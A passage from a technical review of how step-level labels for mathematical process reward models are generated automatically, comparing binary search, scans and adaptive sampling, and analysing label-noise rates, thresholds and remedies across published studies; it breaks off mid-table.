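*MM-PRM* (2025), from Shanghai AI Laboratory and partner institutions, follows OmegaPRM closely. It starts from 10,000 school problems, half multiple-choice and half fill-in-the-blank, each with a meaningful image and a single answer that a program can check. The completer, MM-Policy, is an open model with 8 billion parameters that the team fine-tuned on several million worked problems. It solved about 34% of similar held-out problems. The team used a larger language model to rewrite the training solutions with tags around every step, so MM-Policy marks its own steps and the team didn't have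 to cut its solutions at arbitrary points.

The exploration constant is 0.125, as in OmegaPRM. For each problem, the system stops after 200 searches or 1,000 completions. At eight completions per test, it would reach the completion limit first, after 125 tests.

The run produced about 747,000 step labels, or roughly 75 per problem. If the average problem used at least a tenth of its 1,000 completions, the run yielded less than one label per completion. This is far below the nine or more implied by a literal reading of OmegaPRM's figures, which gives another reason to doubt the way OmegaPRM counted its data points.

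On multiple-choice questions, a completer that guesses among four options has a 90% chance of picking the right one at least once in eight attempts. A flawed prefix can then pass the test by luck, and the search moves on to steps after the error. This is much less likely with fill-in-the-blank questions.

URSA, the framework in *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model*, has no tree. Its "binary error locating engine" searches each wrong solution once and keeps only the labels. The team had less need for reuse, because it had far more problems: its model attempted a training set of about a million, which supplied the 553,000 wrong solutions. The 180,000 correct solutions that the team added amount to about one for every three wrong ones. (The paper gives the total as 773,000, although the two parts add up to 733,000.)

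Sampling the solutions took about 28 hours on 16 GPUs, compared with 20 for finding the errors in them. The sampling temperature, which controls how varied a model's output is, was 1.0 for the solutions and 0.3 for the completions. A lower temperature makes completions more alike, so the 16 in each test probably gave less independent evidence than 16 sampled at 1.0 would have.

The search mainly finds errors that the model makes by itself. To cover misread images, the URSA team also had Gemini 1.5 Flash take correct solutions, change a condition that came from the image, and continue from the altered step, so the position of the error was known without a search. This added about 302,000 examples. Training PRMs without the searched solutions usually did more harm than training them without the inserted errors. On MathVerse, a benchmark of visual mathematics problems, best-of-32 accuracy was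 55.0% with all the data, 53.9% without the inserted errors and 53.0% without the searched solutions. The searched part was more than twice as large, so this doesn't show that its labels were individually better.

### Sampling more where the estimate is uncertain

All these systems sample a fixed number of completions from each prefix, regardless of how clear the result is. Ma, Qi and colleagues (2025) vary the number in *From Static to Dynamic*. Their method, Adaptive Monte Carlo Search, starts with six completions and sorts them into three clusters by length and by the probability the model assigned to their words. It calculates a confidence interval for the success rate in each cluster and samples more completions while the intervals are wide, up to a maximum of 32.

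The final estimate averages the three clusters' success rates, weighted by the number of completions in each cluster. This equals the fraction of all completions that were correct, so the clusters affect only how many completions the method samples.

Uncertain prefixes, with estimates between 0.4 and 0.6, received 20.0 completions on average. Clear prefixes received 6.9 if the estimate was below 0.2 and 7.1 if it was above 0.8. Ma and colleagues compare these figures with a fixed 16 completions per prefix, which they attribute to OmegaPRM and Math-Shepherd, but both used eight. The method uses less than half of 16 on clear prefixes and a quarter more than 16 on uncertain ones. Compared with eight, it saves about one completion per clear prefix and uses 12 more per uncertain one, so the saving would disappear if just 8% of prefixes were uncertain and the rest clear. The paper doesn't give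 the total number of completions for the whole run.

The extra completions make the estimates more precise, which helps here because the estimates serve as soft labels. For binary search, they would be more useful on prefixes with success rates near zero, where the decisions are difficult. A prefix with a success rate of 0.5 has a 98% chance of at least one success in the first six completions, and one success is enough for the search. At a true success rate of 0.1, seven completions all fail almost half the time, yet the method usually stops sampling early on such prefixes. A run that only had to find the position of the first error could stop sampling a prefix at the first success and sample more when there is none.

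Adaptive Monte Carlo Search also uses OmegaPRM's formula for Q to choose which path to extend, but replaces the constant 500 with the length of the problem statement. It multiplies the exploration term by a weight that shrinks with every iteration, so the search gradually shifts from exploring to exploiting. Generating about 200,000 examples took roughly a week on four A800 GPUs, or about 670 GPU-hours.

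According to the paper, some of the training problems came from MATH500, the same 500 problems used to test the finished PRM. The PRM's results on MATH500 are therefore weak evidence that the labels are good.

### Testing the most suspicious step first

Binary search starts in the middle because it uses no information about where the error is. The uncertainty of the model that wrote the solution may help locate the error, since language models tend to be more uncertain where they make mistakes. *Uncertainty-Based Methods for Automated Process Reward Data Construction and Output Aggregation* (Han, Buntine and Shareghi, 2026) uses this uncertainty to choose which steps to test.

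One pipeline calculates the model's uncertainty at each step from the probabilities of its tokens, then ranks the steps by how much uncertainty rose from the previous step. It samples completions after the step with the largest rise. If these do worse than completions from the question alone, by a measure taken from EpicPRM, the pipeline labels all earlier steps correct and labels that step and all later ones wrong. Otherwise it tries the next step in the ranking.

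Han and colleagues compared this with EpicPRM's adaptive binary search on the same 1,500 solutions, of which 1,040 were wrong and needed a search. The last two rows follow from their totals:

| | Adaptive binary search | Uncertainty-driven pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Prefixes tested | 3,144 | 1,498 |
| Completions | 104,980 | 69,250 |
| Tokens generated | 36.44 million | 21.75 million |
| Prefixes tested per wrong solution | 3.0 | 1.4 |
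| Completions per prefix | 33 | 46 |

The pipeline tested 52% fewer prefixes but used only 34% fewer completions, because it sampled more completions per test. Both methods keep sampling until enough completions succeed or they reach a limit, so prefixes whose completions rarely succeed use the most. Every successful search by the pipeline ends on such a prefix, after very few tests of prefixes whose completions succeed more often.

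Much of the saving comes from not checking which step contains the first error. When completions fail after step 7, there is an error somewhere in the first seven steps. Binary search would go on to find it, but the pipeline stops and labels step 7 wrong. In the rectangle solution, that would label steps 5 and 6 correct, although the error is in step 5. Han and colleagues acknowledge that they locate the most uncertain error, which need not be the first. The pipeline can't label step 1 wrong, because there is no earlier step from which uncertainty could rise.

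They also report that the pipeline tested only 1.33 to 1.51 steps per solution, depending on which model wrote it, and take this as a sign that uncertainty is good at locating errors. But a low number of tests is weak evidence that the pipeline found the right step, because any step after the first error should also fail the test. In a ten-step solution with its first error at step 4, seven of the ten prefixes fail, so testing them in random order would take 1.4 tests on average to find one that fails.

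Training results are better evidence. Han and colleagues labelled about 40,000 solutions in different ways and tested the resulting PRMs on ProcessBench, using a score that combines accuracy on solutions with and without errors. The PRM trained on the pipeline's labels scored 40.3, and one trained on first errors from adaptive binary search scored 40.7. Placing the error at a random step gave 23.5, so uncertainty and the test together carry information about where errors are. The comparison lacks a run that tests steps in random order, which would show how much of this information comes from uncertainty.

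The choice of solutions affected the score more than the choice of search. For the 40.3 result, the researchers sampled 32 solutions per question from each of three models and kept those with the highest overall uncertainty, up to six wrong and two correct. When they instead kept the solutions least similar to one another and labelled them with the same pipeline, the score fell to 36.7.

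## How labels go wrong, and how often

A label based on completions can be wrong. A false positive marks a prefix as correct although it contains an error, and a false negative marks a sound prefix as wrong. Luo and colleagues assume that neither occurs when they describe their binary search, then list both among the limitations of their method.

One such mistake can make the search mislabel the rectangle solution, where the slip is in step 5. The search would normally test steps 4, 6 and 5, in that order. Suppose one of the eight completions from step 6 checks the width of 4.5, finds that it gives a perimeter of 24 instead of 26, starts again and reaches the correct answer, 40. The test at step 6 then succeeds, the lower bound moves to 6, and the search never tests step 5. It can return only step 7 or step 8, whose arithmetic is fine. A PRM trained on this solution would be taught to score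 the slip as correct and a harmless later step as wrong.

### One test, two error rates

Take a sound prefix from which the completer reaches the known answer with probability p. If all k completions fail, the prefix gets a false negative label:

false negative rate = (1 − p)^k

Now take a prefix that contains an error, and let r be the probability that a completion reaches the known answer anyway. One such completion is enough for a false positive label:

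false positive rate = 1 − (1 − r)^k

With p = 0.1 and r = 0.05, the two rates are:

| Completions per test (k) | False negative rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.19 |
| 8 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| 16 | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| 32 | 0.03 | 0.81 |

Increasing the number of completions from 8 to 32 nearly eliminates false negatives but more than doubles false positives. No number of completions makes both rates small, because their sum is never below 0.74.

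A stricter rule, such as requiring a minimum share of successes, could separate these two prefixes if k were large enough, because their success rates differ (0.1 and 0.05). Across different questions, a flawed prefix can have a higher success rate than a sound one. A completer may correctly finish a sound prefix of a hard question 10% of the time and repair an error in an easy one 30% of the time. At k = 8, 94% of tests on the flawed prefix would then succeed. Luo's group notes that filtering questions by trial attempts reduces both kinds of error but cannot remove them.

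A completion can also succeed from a flawed prefix without repairing the error. Subhnil and colleagues point out that their tests, like everyone else's, check only the final answer, so a completion that reaches it by an invalid argument counts as a success. The error in the prefix may also have no effect on the answer, or a second error may cancel it.

Some labels are wrong because the answer key is wrong. A sound solution then looks like a failed one, and the search still returns a "first error" in it. When Zheng and colleagues built ProcessBench, fewer than 1% of the solutions had a wrong final answer according to the key but no error according to the human experts. Most of these were Olympiad-level. Wrong keys can be much more common on newer and harder questions. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's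 Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult questions, and found that the official answer to 16 of them was incorrect or physically impossible. Trial attempts catch some of these cases, because a completer rarely reaches the key's wrong answer by accident, but they miss cases where the key contains a common mistake.

### A wrong test inside the search

When a run tests every prefix and keeps every result, a wrong test result makes one label wrong. In a scan or a binary search, it can make several labels wrong, because each result also determines which prefix, if any, the run tests next.

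This example assumes a solution of 16 steps with its first error at step 7. The false negative rate is a on every sound prefix, the false positive rate is b on every flawed one, and the tests are independent. The rates used below are invented for illustration.

Binary search tests steps 8, 4, 6 and 7. It returns step 7 only if the two sound prefixes (4 and 6) succeed and the two flawed ones (8 and 7) fail. A scan tests steps 1 to 7 in order, so six sound prefixes have to succeed and one flawed prefix has to fail:

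binary search is right with probability (1 − a)² × (1 − b)²

a scan is right with probability (1 − a)⁶ × (1 − b)

The table compares a completer that makes both mistakes equally often with one that rarely fails from a sound prefix but often repairs errors:

| | Binary search, a = b = 0.05 | Scan, a = b = 0.05 | Binary search, a = 0.01, b = 0.3 | Scan, a = 0.01, b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label at step 7 (right) | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
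| Label too early | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Label too late | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| Average distance from step 7 | 0.4 steps | 1.0 steps | 1.5 steps | 0.6 steps |

False negatives affect the scan more, because it tests every sound prefix, while false positives affect binary search more, because it tests two flawed prefixes and the scan tests only one. For this solution, the scan is more accurate when b is more than about four times a.

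Binary search and the scan also misplace labels by different distances. If the test at step 8 succeeds by mistake, binary search discards the first eight steps, and the earliest step it can return is step 9. If the test at step 12 succeeds too, the label ends up at step 13 or later, which happens to 9% of solutions when b is 0.3. The scan would need six false positives in a row to reach step 13, because each one moves it forward by only one step. False negatives can cause larger errors in the scan than in binary search. A false negative at step 1 stops the scan there, six steps too early, while binary search can still return step 4 after a false negative at step 4.

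A label that is three steps off mislabels three prefixes, so the last row of the table is also the average number of wrong prefix labels per solution. Testing every prefix and keeping every result would produce 6a + 9b wrong labels on average, which is 0.75 for the first completer and 2.8 for the second. (The sixteenth prefix needs no test because the final answer is wrong.) Even where binary search does worse than a scan, it produces about half as many wrong prefix labels as keeping every result.

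The accuracy of both methods depends on where the error is. If it is in step 1, all four of the binary search's tests are on flawed prefixes, and with b = 0.3 the search is right only 24% of the time, compared with 70% for a scan. If the error is in step 16, the search must judge four sound prefixes correctly and the scan must judge fifteen. With a = 0.05, the search is right 81% of the time and the scan 46%.

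With eight completions per test, a repair rate of only 4.4% gives a false positive rate of 0.3, and a success rate of 44% from sound prefixes gives a false negative rate of 0.01. A completer that solves its questions fairly often and occasionally corrects a mistake could easily have both error rates.

### Why real tests are not independent

The calculation uses the same false negative rate for every sound prefix. In practice, the success rate tends to rise as a sound solution approaches its answer, so the earliest prefixes are the most likely to get a false negative label. A scan has to pass all of these early prefixes, while binary search skips most.

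In the eight-step illustration by Luo's group, the first error was at step 7, and the estimated success rates were 0.25 after step 4 and 0.5 after step 6. Suppose these are the true rates, and that the rates after steps 1, 2, 3 and 5 are 0.1, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.35. With eight completions per test, binary search would get past the two sound prefixes it tests 90% of the time, while a scan would get past all six only 20% of the time. Binary search may therefore have a larger advantage on hard questions than constant rates suggest.

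Repair rates probably fall along the solution too, because a completer is less likely to undo an error once several more steps have used the wrong value. This also favours binary search when the midpoint is far beyond the error, but it helps little when the error is at step 7 of 16, because the first test is at step 8.

The tests are dependent in a second way, because they all use the same question and completer. Each test samples new completions, so bad luck in one does not carry over to the next. But a completer that recognises a certain slip when continuing from step 7 will often recognise it from step 8 as well, and one that doesn't know the method the question requires may fail from every early prefix.

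In the extreme case, an average b of 0.3 could mean that the completer always repairs 30% of errors and never repairs the rest. If false negatives cluster by question in the same way, binary search and the scan are both right 69% of the time (0.99 × 0.7). For binary search, that is far above the 48% in the table, but its mistakes are larger because when the completer always repairs the error, every test succeeds and both procedures return the last step. Real labelling runs should fall between this extreme and full independence.

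Repeating a test is also less useful when mistakes are related, because repeated checks then give less confidence than they would if the errors were independent. *Local Search with Correlated Randomness* (2026), a theoretical paper on searching an ordered list with unreliable comparisons, makes this point about errors that can be predicted from past errors. Its search takes majority votes and can leave an interval it entered by mistake, so one bad move sets the search back by about one step. The labelling searches described so far never return to a half they have discarded.

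### Hard questions give early labels, easy ones give late labels

The published measurements of label noise come from scans and per-step labelling, so they show how often the underlying test is wrong but are only indirect evidence of how often binary search is wrong.

Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, examined where labelling mistakes fall. They relabelled the 3,400 solutions in ProcessBench, whose first errors human experts had marked, using four completers (Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 and 7 billion). Each completer wrote eight completions per prefix, and the first prefix with no correct completion marked the predicted first error. The researchers also sampled 16 completions from each question alone to measure how hard it was for each completer.

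Labels that came too early were concentrated on questions that the completer rarely solved. The false negative formula predicts this, since a low success rate from the question usually means low success rates from the first few steps. For the Qwen models, labels that came too late were mostly on questions that the completer usually solved, which Ding's group attributes to these models' stronger ability to correct errors. For the Llama models, late labels were spread more evenly.

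Most of the correct labels were on questions that the completer solved often, but even there the labels tended to be approximate. Among questions with a success rate of at least 75%, wrong labels were more often late than early, and were rarer the further they were from the true error. Ding and colleagues suggest that a completer can repair the first mistake but fails after further mistakes, which puts the label a step or two late.

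Overall, 56.2% of the labels from the 8-billion-parameter Llama model were wrong, and 51.8% of those from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. These figures don't transfer directly to a binary-search run on MATH questions, for three reasons:

- Of the 3,400 solutions in ProcessBench, 2,000 are to Olympiad-level problems, which are harder than the usual training questions.
- Half of the solutions have correct final answers, so a binary search would never receive them.
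- A label one step away from the human one counts as wrong, just like a label ten steps away.

If the arithmetic above is a fair guide, binary search would place fewer labels too early on the hard questions, because it skips the prefixes where the scan most often stops by mistake. On the easy questions, its late labels would probably be further from the true error than the scan's. The Ding team could have checked this, since they had both the human labels and the completers, but they ran only the scan. They chose it over OmegaPRM's tree search because each search in a tree can start only after the previous one finishes, which makes large runs slow. They say their results are comparable to tree search's, but report no comparison of the labels.

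### Larger completers do not give steadily better labels

In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a better completer produces better labels. They used per-step labelling on part of PRM800K's test set and compared the hard labels from seven Qwen2.5 models with the human ones. F1 is a score between 0 and 1 that combines the share of steps in one class that a method finds with the share of its picks that are right.

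| Completer | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, base | 0.655 | 0.698 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, instruction-tuned | 0.665 | 0.650 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, base | 0.646 | 0.674 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.665 | 0.671 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.610 | 0.521 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, instruction-tuned | 0.610 | 0.551 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, instruction-tuned | 0.631 | 0.549 |

The 32-billion-parameter model gave less accurate labels than a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model. Within each model family, size made little difference. Xie and colleagues also report that sampling more completions did not bring the labels close to human labels. Both results fit the two formulas, because a stronger completer and a larger k each reduce false negatives but increase false positives.

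An accuracy of 61% to 67% is low. The paper doesn't give the share of correct steps in its test set, but if F1 is the usual score over all the steps together, the published accuracy and F1 figures imply that each class makes up about 40% to 60% of the steps. Always guessing the more common class would therefore be right at most about 60% of the time, only slightly less often than the completers.

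Xie's group concludes more broadly that the method measures the wrong thing. Whether a step is correct depends only on the solution, but the success rate also depends on the model that completes it. A positive label on a repairable error accurately predicts that a particular model will recover, and is a mistake only if the verifier is supposed to judge the step itself.

In two examples from their paper, a PRM trained on such labels gave 40 points out of 100 to a correct conversion of a base-3 number and 89 to a step that treated 481 as prime (it is 13 × 37). The examples are hand-picked, and a verifier can make such mistakes for reasons other than its labels, but false negatives and false positives in the labels would cause these kinds of mistakes.

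*Athena* (2025), which covers problems with images, reports much higher label accuracies, between 78.2% and 94.1% on 50 sampled questions, depending on the strength of the completer and on whether a filter had removed doubtful labels. The sample is small, and the results are hard to compare with Xie's because accuracy depends heavily on how many steps are wrong to begin with. In VisualPRM400K, a large dataset of per-step labels for problems with images, only 3.6% of the labels are negative. If 3.6% of the steps were actually wrong, a method that called every step correct would be more than 96% accurate but would never find an error.

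In *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) found indirect evidence of false positives in that dataset, which has hard labels from 16 completions per step. They trained PRMs on different quarters of the data. One quarter contained the solutions with the lowest average success rates, and another favoured solutions with both positive and negative labels. The second quarter had a similar share of negative labels (11.0% against 12.6%) but a higher average success rate (0.72 against 0.60), and it produced the better PRM.

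Li and colleagues conclude that positive labels based on very few successes are often wrong and act like flipped labels in training. The experiment doesn't prove this, since the two quarters also differed in other ways, such as the difficulty of their questions. But simple arithmetic supports it. Exactly one success in 16 completions is about as likely from a sound prefix with a success rate of 0.1 (33%) as from a flawed prefix with a repair rate of 0.05 (37%), so it gives almost no evidence about which of the two produced it.

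Sun and colleagues saw the same overlap when they compared completions with human labels for 1,000 steps from PRM800K. Some steps that people had marked wrong still led to at least one right answer, and some correct steps lowered the success rate, perhaps because they took an unusual route that was hard for the completers to continue.

### Right answers with flawed steps

Labelling runs usually mark every step as correct in a solution that reaches the right answer, so any wrong steps in it are mislabelled. In ProcessBench, 521 of the 1,700 solutions with right answers contain an error, and the share ranges from 3.5% on GSM8K to 51.8% on Omni-MATH. Zheng's group found no model that stood out as especially prone to this. The rate was higher on harder problems for all twelve models that wrote solutions.

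Those were open-weight models from 2024, but newer models also reach correct answers through faulty reasoning. Yeadon and colleagues collected solutions to 79 of the Humanity's Last Exam physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, three of the strongest models at the time. Of the 154 solutions with correct answers, 24 (16%) contained a reasoning error. This result shouldn't be read as an improvement on ProcessBench, because physics derivations differ too much from competition mathematics.

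The effect on a labelling run depends on how many solutions with correct final answers it includes and how hard the questions are. At ProcessBench's rates, nearly one in five supposedly error-free examples would contain a false positive label in a run on MATH questions, and about one in thirty in a run on GSM8K.

Using completions to check solutions that appear error-free is unreliable, and Ding's group also decided that it would take too much compute. They found that these solutions are much less likely to contain an error when the completer usually solves the question, so they took their positive examples from such questions.

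The same figures are also a reason to trust the test itself less. The test counts a completion as successful if its final answer is right, but on Olympiad-level problems a large share of solutions with right answers contain a mistake somewhere. A successful completion is weaker evidence that the prefix is correct the more often models reach right answers through flawed reasoning.

### How far people agree on the first error

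All these measurements treat the human label as the truth, yet people often disagree about where the first error is. For the roughly 70% of solutions that Zheng's group did not have to discard for lack of agreement, this is how often the first three experts already agreed:

| | Solutions with an error | Solutions without an error |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 85.0% |
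| Omni-MATH | 47.8% | 80.1% |

Experts agree much more easily that a solution is sound than on where a flawed one goes wrong. Even on grade-school problems, a third of the flawed solutions needed a fourth or fifth expert. Across the whole dataset, the first three experts agreed on about 66% of the solutions that were kept, which is less than half of all the solutions they labelled. Zheng's group had also given the experts reference solutions, after they reported being unsure about the harder problems.

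Agreement was lower still on the physics questions. In a pilot study by Yeadon's group, six annotators independently marked 18 solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step. Allowing a difference of one step raised this to 64%. The largest source of disagreement was exploratory reasoning, where a model tries an approach and then drops it. For the main study, the group decided to count false statements made during exploration as errors, but not the choice of a bad approach.

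For the main study, physicists labelled 174 of the 237 solutions, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 labelled all of them through a structured debate. When the physicists and the models both named a step, they chose the same one 51% of the time, compared with 15% expected by chance. The lead author settled the disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label.

If two physicists often differ by a step, an automatic label that is one step late may be no worse than a second physicist's label. But human disagreement can't account for most of the 52% to 56% noise that Ding's group measured in automatic labels, because ProcessBench kept only the solutions on which three experts had agreed. The solutions it dropped were presumably harder to judge, and automatic labels may be even less reliable on those.

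### The missing comparison

No published study seems to compare binary-search labels directly with per-step labels and check both against human readers. In 2024, Luo's group called for a thorough comparison of human and automatic labels and said it was uncertain how label noise affected their PRM. Sun's group later ran a scan and a plain binary search on the same 800 wrong solutions, which would have been enough to show how often the two disagree, but published only how much computation each took.

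The nearest substitute is a replay by Subhnil's group. They had already estimated success rates at every second step of 818 solutions by the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, all of which became unrecoverable partway through. They then ran a search that looked up these stored estimates one at a time. The search ended within two steps of the answer from the full set of estimates in 80.4% of cases, and read an average of 6.6 prefixes per solution.

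This suggests that reading fewer prefixes makes a search moderately less accurate. New sampling noise can't explain the remaining fifth, because the search and the full reading used the same numbers. However, two steps is a generous margin when each step has at least 400 tokens. The target was also the point after which the model no longer recovers, not the first error that a person would mark. That target is noisy too. When the group relabelled some of the same solutions with twice as many completions, it assigned some of them a different failure type.

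The full comparison would take little compute. ProcessBench has 1,700 solutions with a wrong final answer and a human-marked first error. Labelling them all by binary search, at about three tests per solution and eight completions per test, would take roughly 41,000 completions, less than a third of what Sun's group used for its plain binary search.

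## Making the labels cleaner

Some wrong labels come from chance in sampling, and testing the same prefix again would probably correct them. Others come from the completer's abilities, which a second test doesn't change. The remedies differ in which of these errors they can fix. Most of the groups that proposed them tested steps one by one instead of using binary search.

### Comparing success rates

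The usual rule calls a prefix correct if at least one completion succeeds. Suppose a completer solves the rectangle question 60% of the time, and reaches the correct answer, 40, in 20% of its completions from the flawed step 5. Eight completions from step 5 then include at least one success 83% of the time, so the rule usually labels the flawed prefix correct. It doesn't account for the drop in the success rate from 60% to 20%.

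EpicPRM, from Sun and colleagues, uses this drop. It calculates a ratio for each tested prefix:

ratio at step t = success rate from prefix t / success rate from the bare question

If the ratio is 0.5 or less, EpicPRM labels the step wrong. Here the ratio is 0.2 / 0.6, or 0.33, so step 5 is correctly labelled wrong. The rule targets false positives, and extra completions make it more accurate. With 32 completions each from the question and step 5, it would label step 5 wrong about 90% of the time, whereas the usual rule would almost always label it correct.

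To choose the threshold, Sun's group calculated the ratio for the 1,000 PRM800K steps it had compared with human labels. Steps with higher ratios were more often correct, and the group's experts chose 0.5 after checking random samples. The group reports that any threshold between 0 and 1 would separate correct from wrong steps better than the usual rule. It gives no accuracy figure for the resulting labels, and says that a full study of other thresholds would have taken too many resources.

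EpicPRM also replaces the plain count of successes with a weighted one. Sun's group argues that a count from a small sample depends too much on chance, and that the estimate should reflect how probable each completion was. It measures this by perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text predictable and high when it finds it surprising. The published formula, which EpicPRM averages over two completers, is:

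weighted success rate = (sum of log perplexity over successful completions) / (sum of log perplexity over all completions)

As printed, the formula gives more weight to unlikely completions, the opposite of what the group intended. With one successful completion at a log perplexity of 0.1 and one failed completion at 0.3, it gives a success rate of 0.1 / 0.4, or 0.25, even though the successful completion is more probable. A plain count gives 0.5. The error may be only in the printed formula and not in the code. But even a corrected version would be questionable, because probable completions already turn up more often in a random sample, so weighting them by probability counts their probability twice.

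The distortion affects both success rates in the ratio, so the label often stays the same. If failed completions have three times the log perplexity of successful ones, the fall from 0.6 to 0.2 gives a ratio of 0.23 instead of 0.33, which is still below 0.5. But a fall from 0.6 to 0.35 gives a ratio of 0.46 instead of 0.58, so the step is labelled wrong instead of correct.

*GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides the success rate after each step by the rate after the previous step, instead of by the rate from the question alone, and labels the step wrong if the ratio is below 0.8. This helps with late errors. If the success rate rises from 0.6 at the question to 0.9 after step 4, then falls to 0.35 after step 5, EpicPRM accepts step 5 because its ratio is 0.35/0.6, or 0.58, while GenPRM rejects it because its ratio is 0.35/0.9, or 0.39.

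The stricter comparison needs more completions. Zhao's group samples 32 per step on easy questions, 64 on most others and 128 on questions with a success rate below 0.1. Even so, chance can produce a false negative. If a sound step leaves the success rate unchanged at 0.5, two estimates from 64 completions each give a ratio below 0.8 about 10% of the time. At a success rate of 0.05, with 128 completions each, this happens about a third of the time.

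### Why a higher threshold can make things worse

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), Zhang, Zheng and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team labelled three million training examples with eight completions per step. They then trained verifiers with thresholds from 1/8 to 7/8. As the threshold rose, the verifiers got worse at both choosing solutions and locating errors, so the group recommends the usual rule.

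This doesn't contradict Sun's choice of 0.5, because Zhang's thresholds are absolute and Sun's is relative. The table shows how three rules would usually label four made-up steps, with eight completions for the usual rule:

| | Success rate from the question | Success rate after the step | At least one success | At least half succeed | EpicPRM's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound step, hard question | 0.2 | 0.25 | correct | wrong | correct |
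| Slip that the completer sometimes repairs | 0.6 | 0.2 | correct | wrong | wrong |
| Slip that the completer usually repairs | 0.95 | 0.6 | correct | correct | correct |
| Sound but unusual step | 0.6 | 0.25 | correct | wrong | wrong |

Hard questions probably cause much of the harm. When a completer solves a question only 20% of the time, most sound prefixes fail an absolute threshold of one half, and the search tends to label step 1 as the first error. Zhang's group deleted every step after the first one labelled wrong, so each early false negative also removed sound steps from the training data. A relative threshold avoids this by requiring a lower success rate on hard questions.

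The last two rows show where the relative rule fails. It accepts a slip that the completer repairs easily, and it rejects a sound step that takes a route that is hard for the completer to continue. It is unknown how often this happens compared with the usual rule's mistakes. Zhang's group tested no relative threshold, and Sun's group didn't label the same solutions by both rules and train on each set of labels.

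Another option is to keep the usual rule but avoid the solutions where it is least reliable. Li and colleagues rank solutions by a score that uses only the success rates already stored in the dataset. The score favours solutions that contain both correct and wrong steps, and whose "correct" labels come from high success rates. For one of their two base models, a verifier trained on a tenth of the data, chosen this way, matched one trained on all of it. Selecting solutions this way removes many doubtful positive labels without turning any of them into false negatives, but it also removes sound solutions to hard questions.

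### Repeating doubtful tests

Another approach is to keep the rule and make each test more reliable. The theory of noisy binary search shows how many samples this should take. Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, study n coins with unknown biases, sorted so that each is at least as likely to land heads as the one before. The task is to find where the probability of heads crosses a target, to within a margin ε.

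In a labelling run, each prefix can be treated as a coin and each completion as a flip. A wrong final answer counts as heads, because failures should become more common along a flawed solution. Karp and Kleinberg had earlier shown that the number of flips must grow in proportion to log n / ε², where n is the length of the solution and ε is the margin. Doubling the length therefore adds few completions, but halving the margin requires four times as many.

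Gretta and Price's algorithm never relies on a single test. For a target of 0.5, it works like this:

1. Give every gap between neighbouring coins the same weight.
2. Flip the coin at the point that divides the total weight in half.
3. Multiply the weights on the side that the result favours by 1 + 2ε, and those on the other side by 1 − 2ε.
4. Repeat until the budget for this stage is spent, then test a few of the gaps where the search spent its time.

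A misleading flip only shifts some weight, so the search can return to a half that it had left.

For small margins, the leading term in the number of coin flips (here, completions) is 2τ(1 − τ)/ε² × ln n, where τ is the target success rate, ε is the margin and n is the number of steps. In a 16-step solution, finding where the success rate crosses 0.5 with a margin of 0.1 would take about 140 completions, and finding where it crosses 0.1 with a margin of 0.05 would take about 200. Ordinary binary search, with four tests of eight completions each, takes 32. The estimate omits smaller terms, which matter more on short solutions. In Gretta and Price's experiments, the algorithm beat simple repetition only with about 1,000 coins (here, steps) or more, and few solutions have even 100 steps.

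Simple repetition is therefore the better choice here. In the earlier 16-step example with its first error at step 7, each test has a 5% chance of being wrong, and the search is right 81% of the time. Testing each prefix twice, and a third time if the first two results differ, reduces the chance that the majority result is wrong to 0.7%. The search is then right 97% of the time and uses about twice as many completions.

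The run has to count each test's vote separately, because pooling the completions from three tests and accepting any success would raise the false positive rate from 5% to 14%.

Voting also makes labels less accurate when the completer often repairs errors. With eight completions per test, a flawed prefix passes more than half of its tests if the completer repairs the error in over 8.3% of completions. At a repair rate of 20%, a flawed prefix passes a single test 83% of the time and a best-of-three vote 93% of the time. Repetition removes sampling error but not this systematic error. Even unlimited completions would show only that the success rate is 20%, not whether the completer is repairing an error or struggling with a sound prefix.

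If repetition costs too much, the run can at least record how much evidence it has. One success in four completions and eight in 32 both give an estimate of 0.25, but the second is much more reliable. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) argues for training on the count, K successes out of N, because a verifier that has to match the exact fraction may learn the sampling noise. The natural loss for a count is

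−K log p − (N − K) log(1 − p)

where p is the verifier's prediction. This is exactly N times the usual loss for a soft label. For a verifier that predicts a single probability, switching to counts therefore only gives more weight to prefixes with more completions. If every prefix has eight, nothing changes unless the verifier also predicts how uncertain it is.

### Discounting completions that correct the prefix

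Xie and colleagues address errors that later steps repair. They sample completions from every step as usual, then prompt a language model to judge whether a later step in each successful completion explicitly corrects the step under test. If it does, the completion counts as a failure for that step. They then apply the usual rule to the remaining successes.

In the rectangle solution, a completion from step 5 might include "this gives a perimeter of 24, so the subtraction was wrong" and go on to reach 40. That completion would no longer count as evidence that step 5 is correct. A completion that uses 20 in place of 18 without noting the change is harder for the judge to catch.

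Xie's group compared the labels with human ones before and after the correction, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the judge. These are the results for four of the seven completers:

| Completer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, base | 0.655 | 0.669 | 0.698 | 0.731 |
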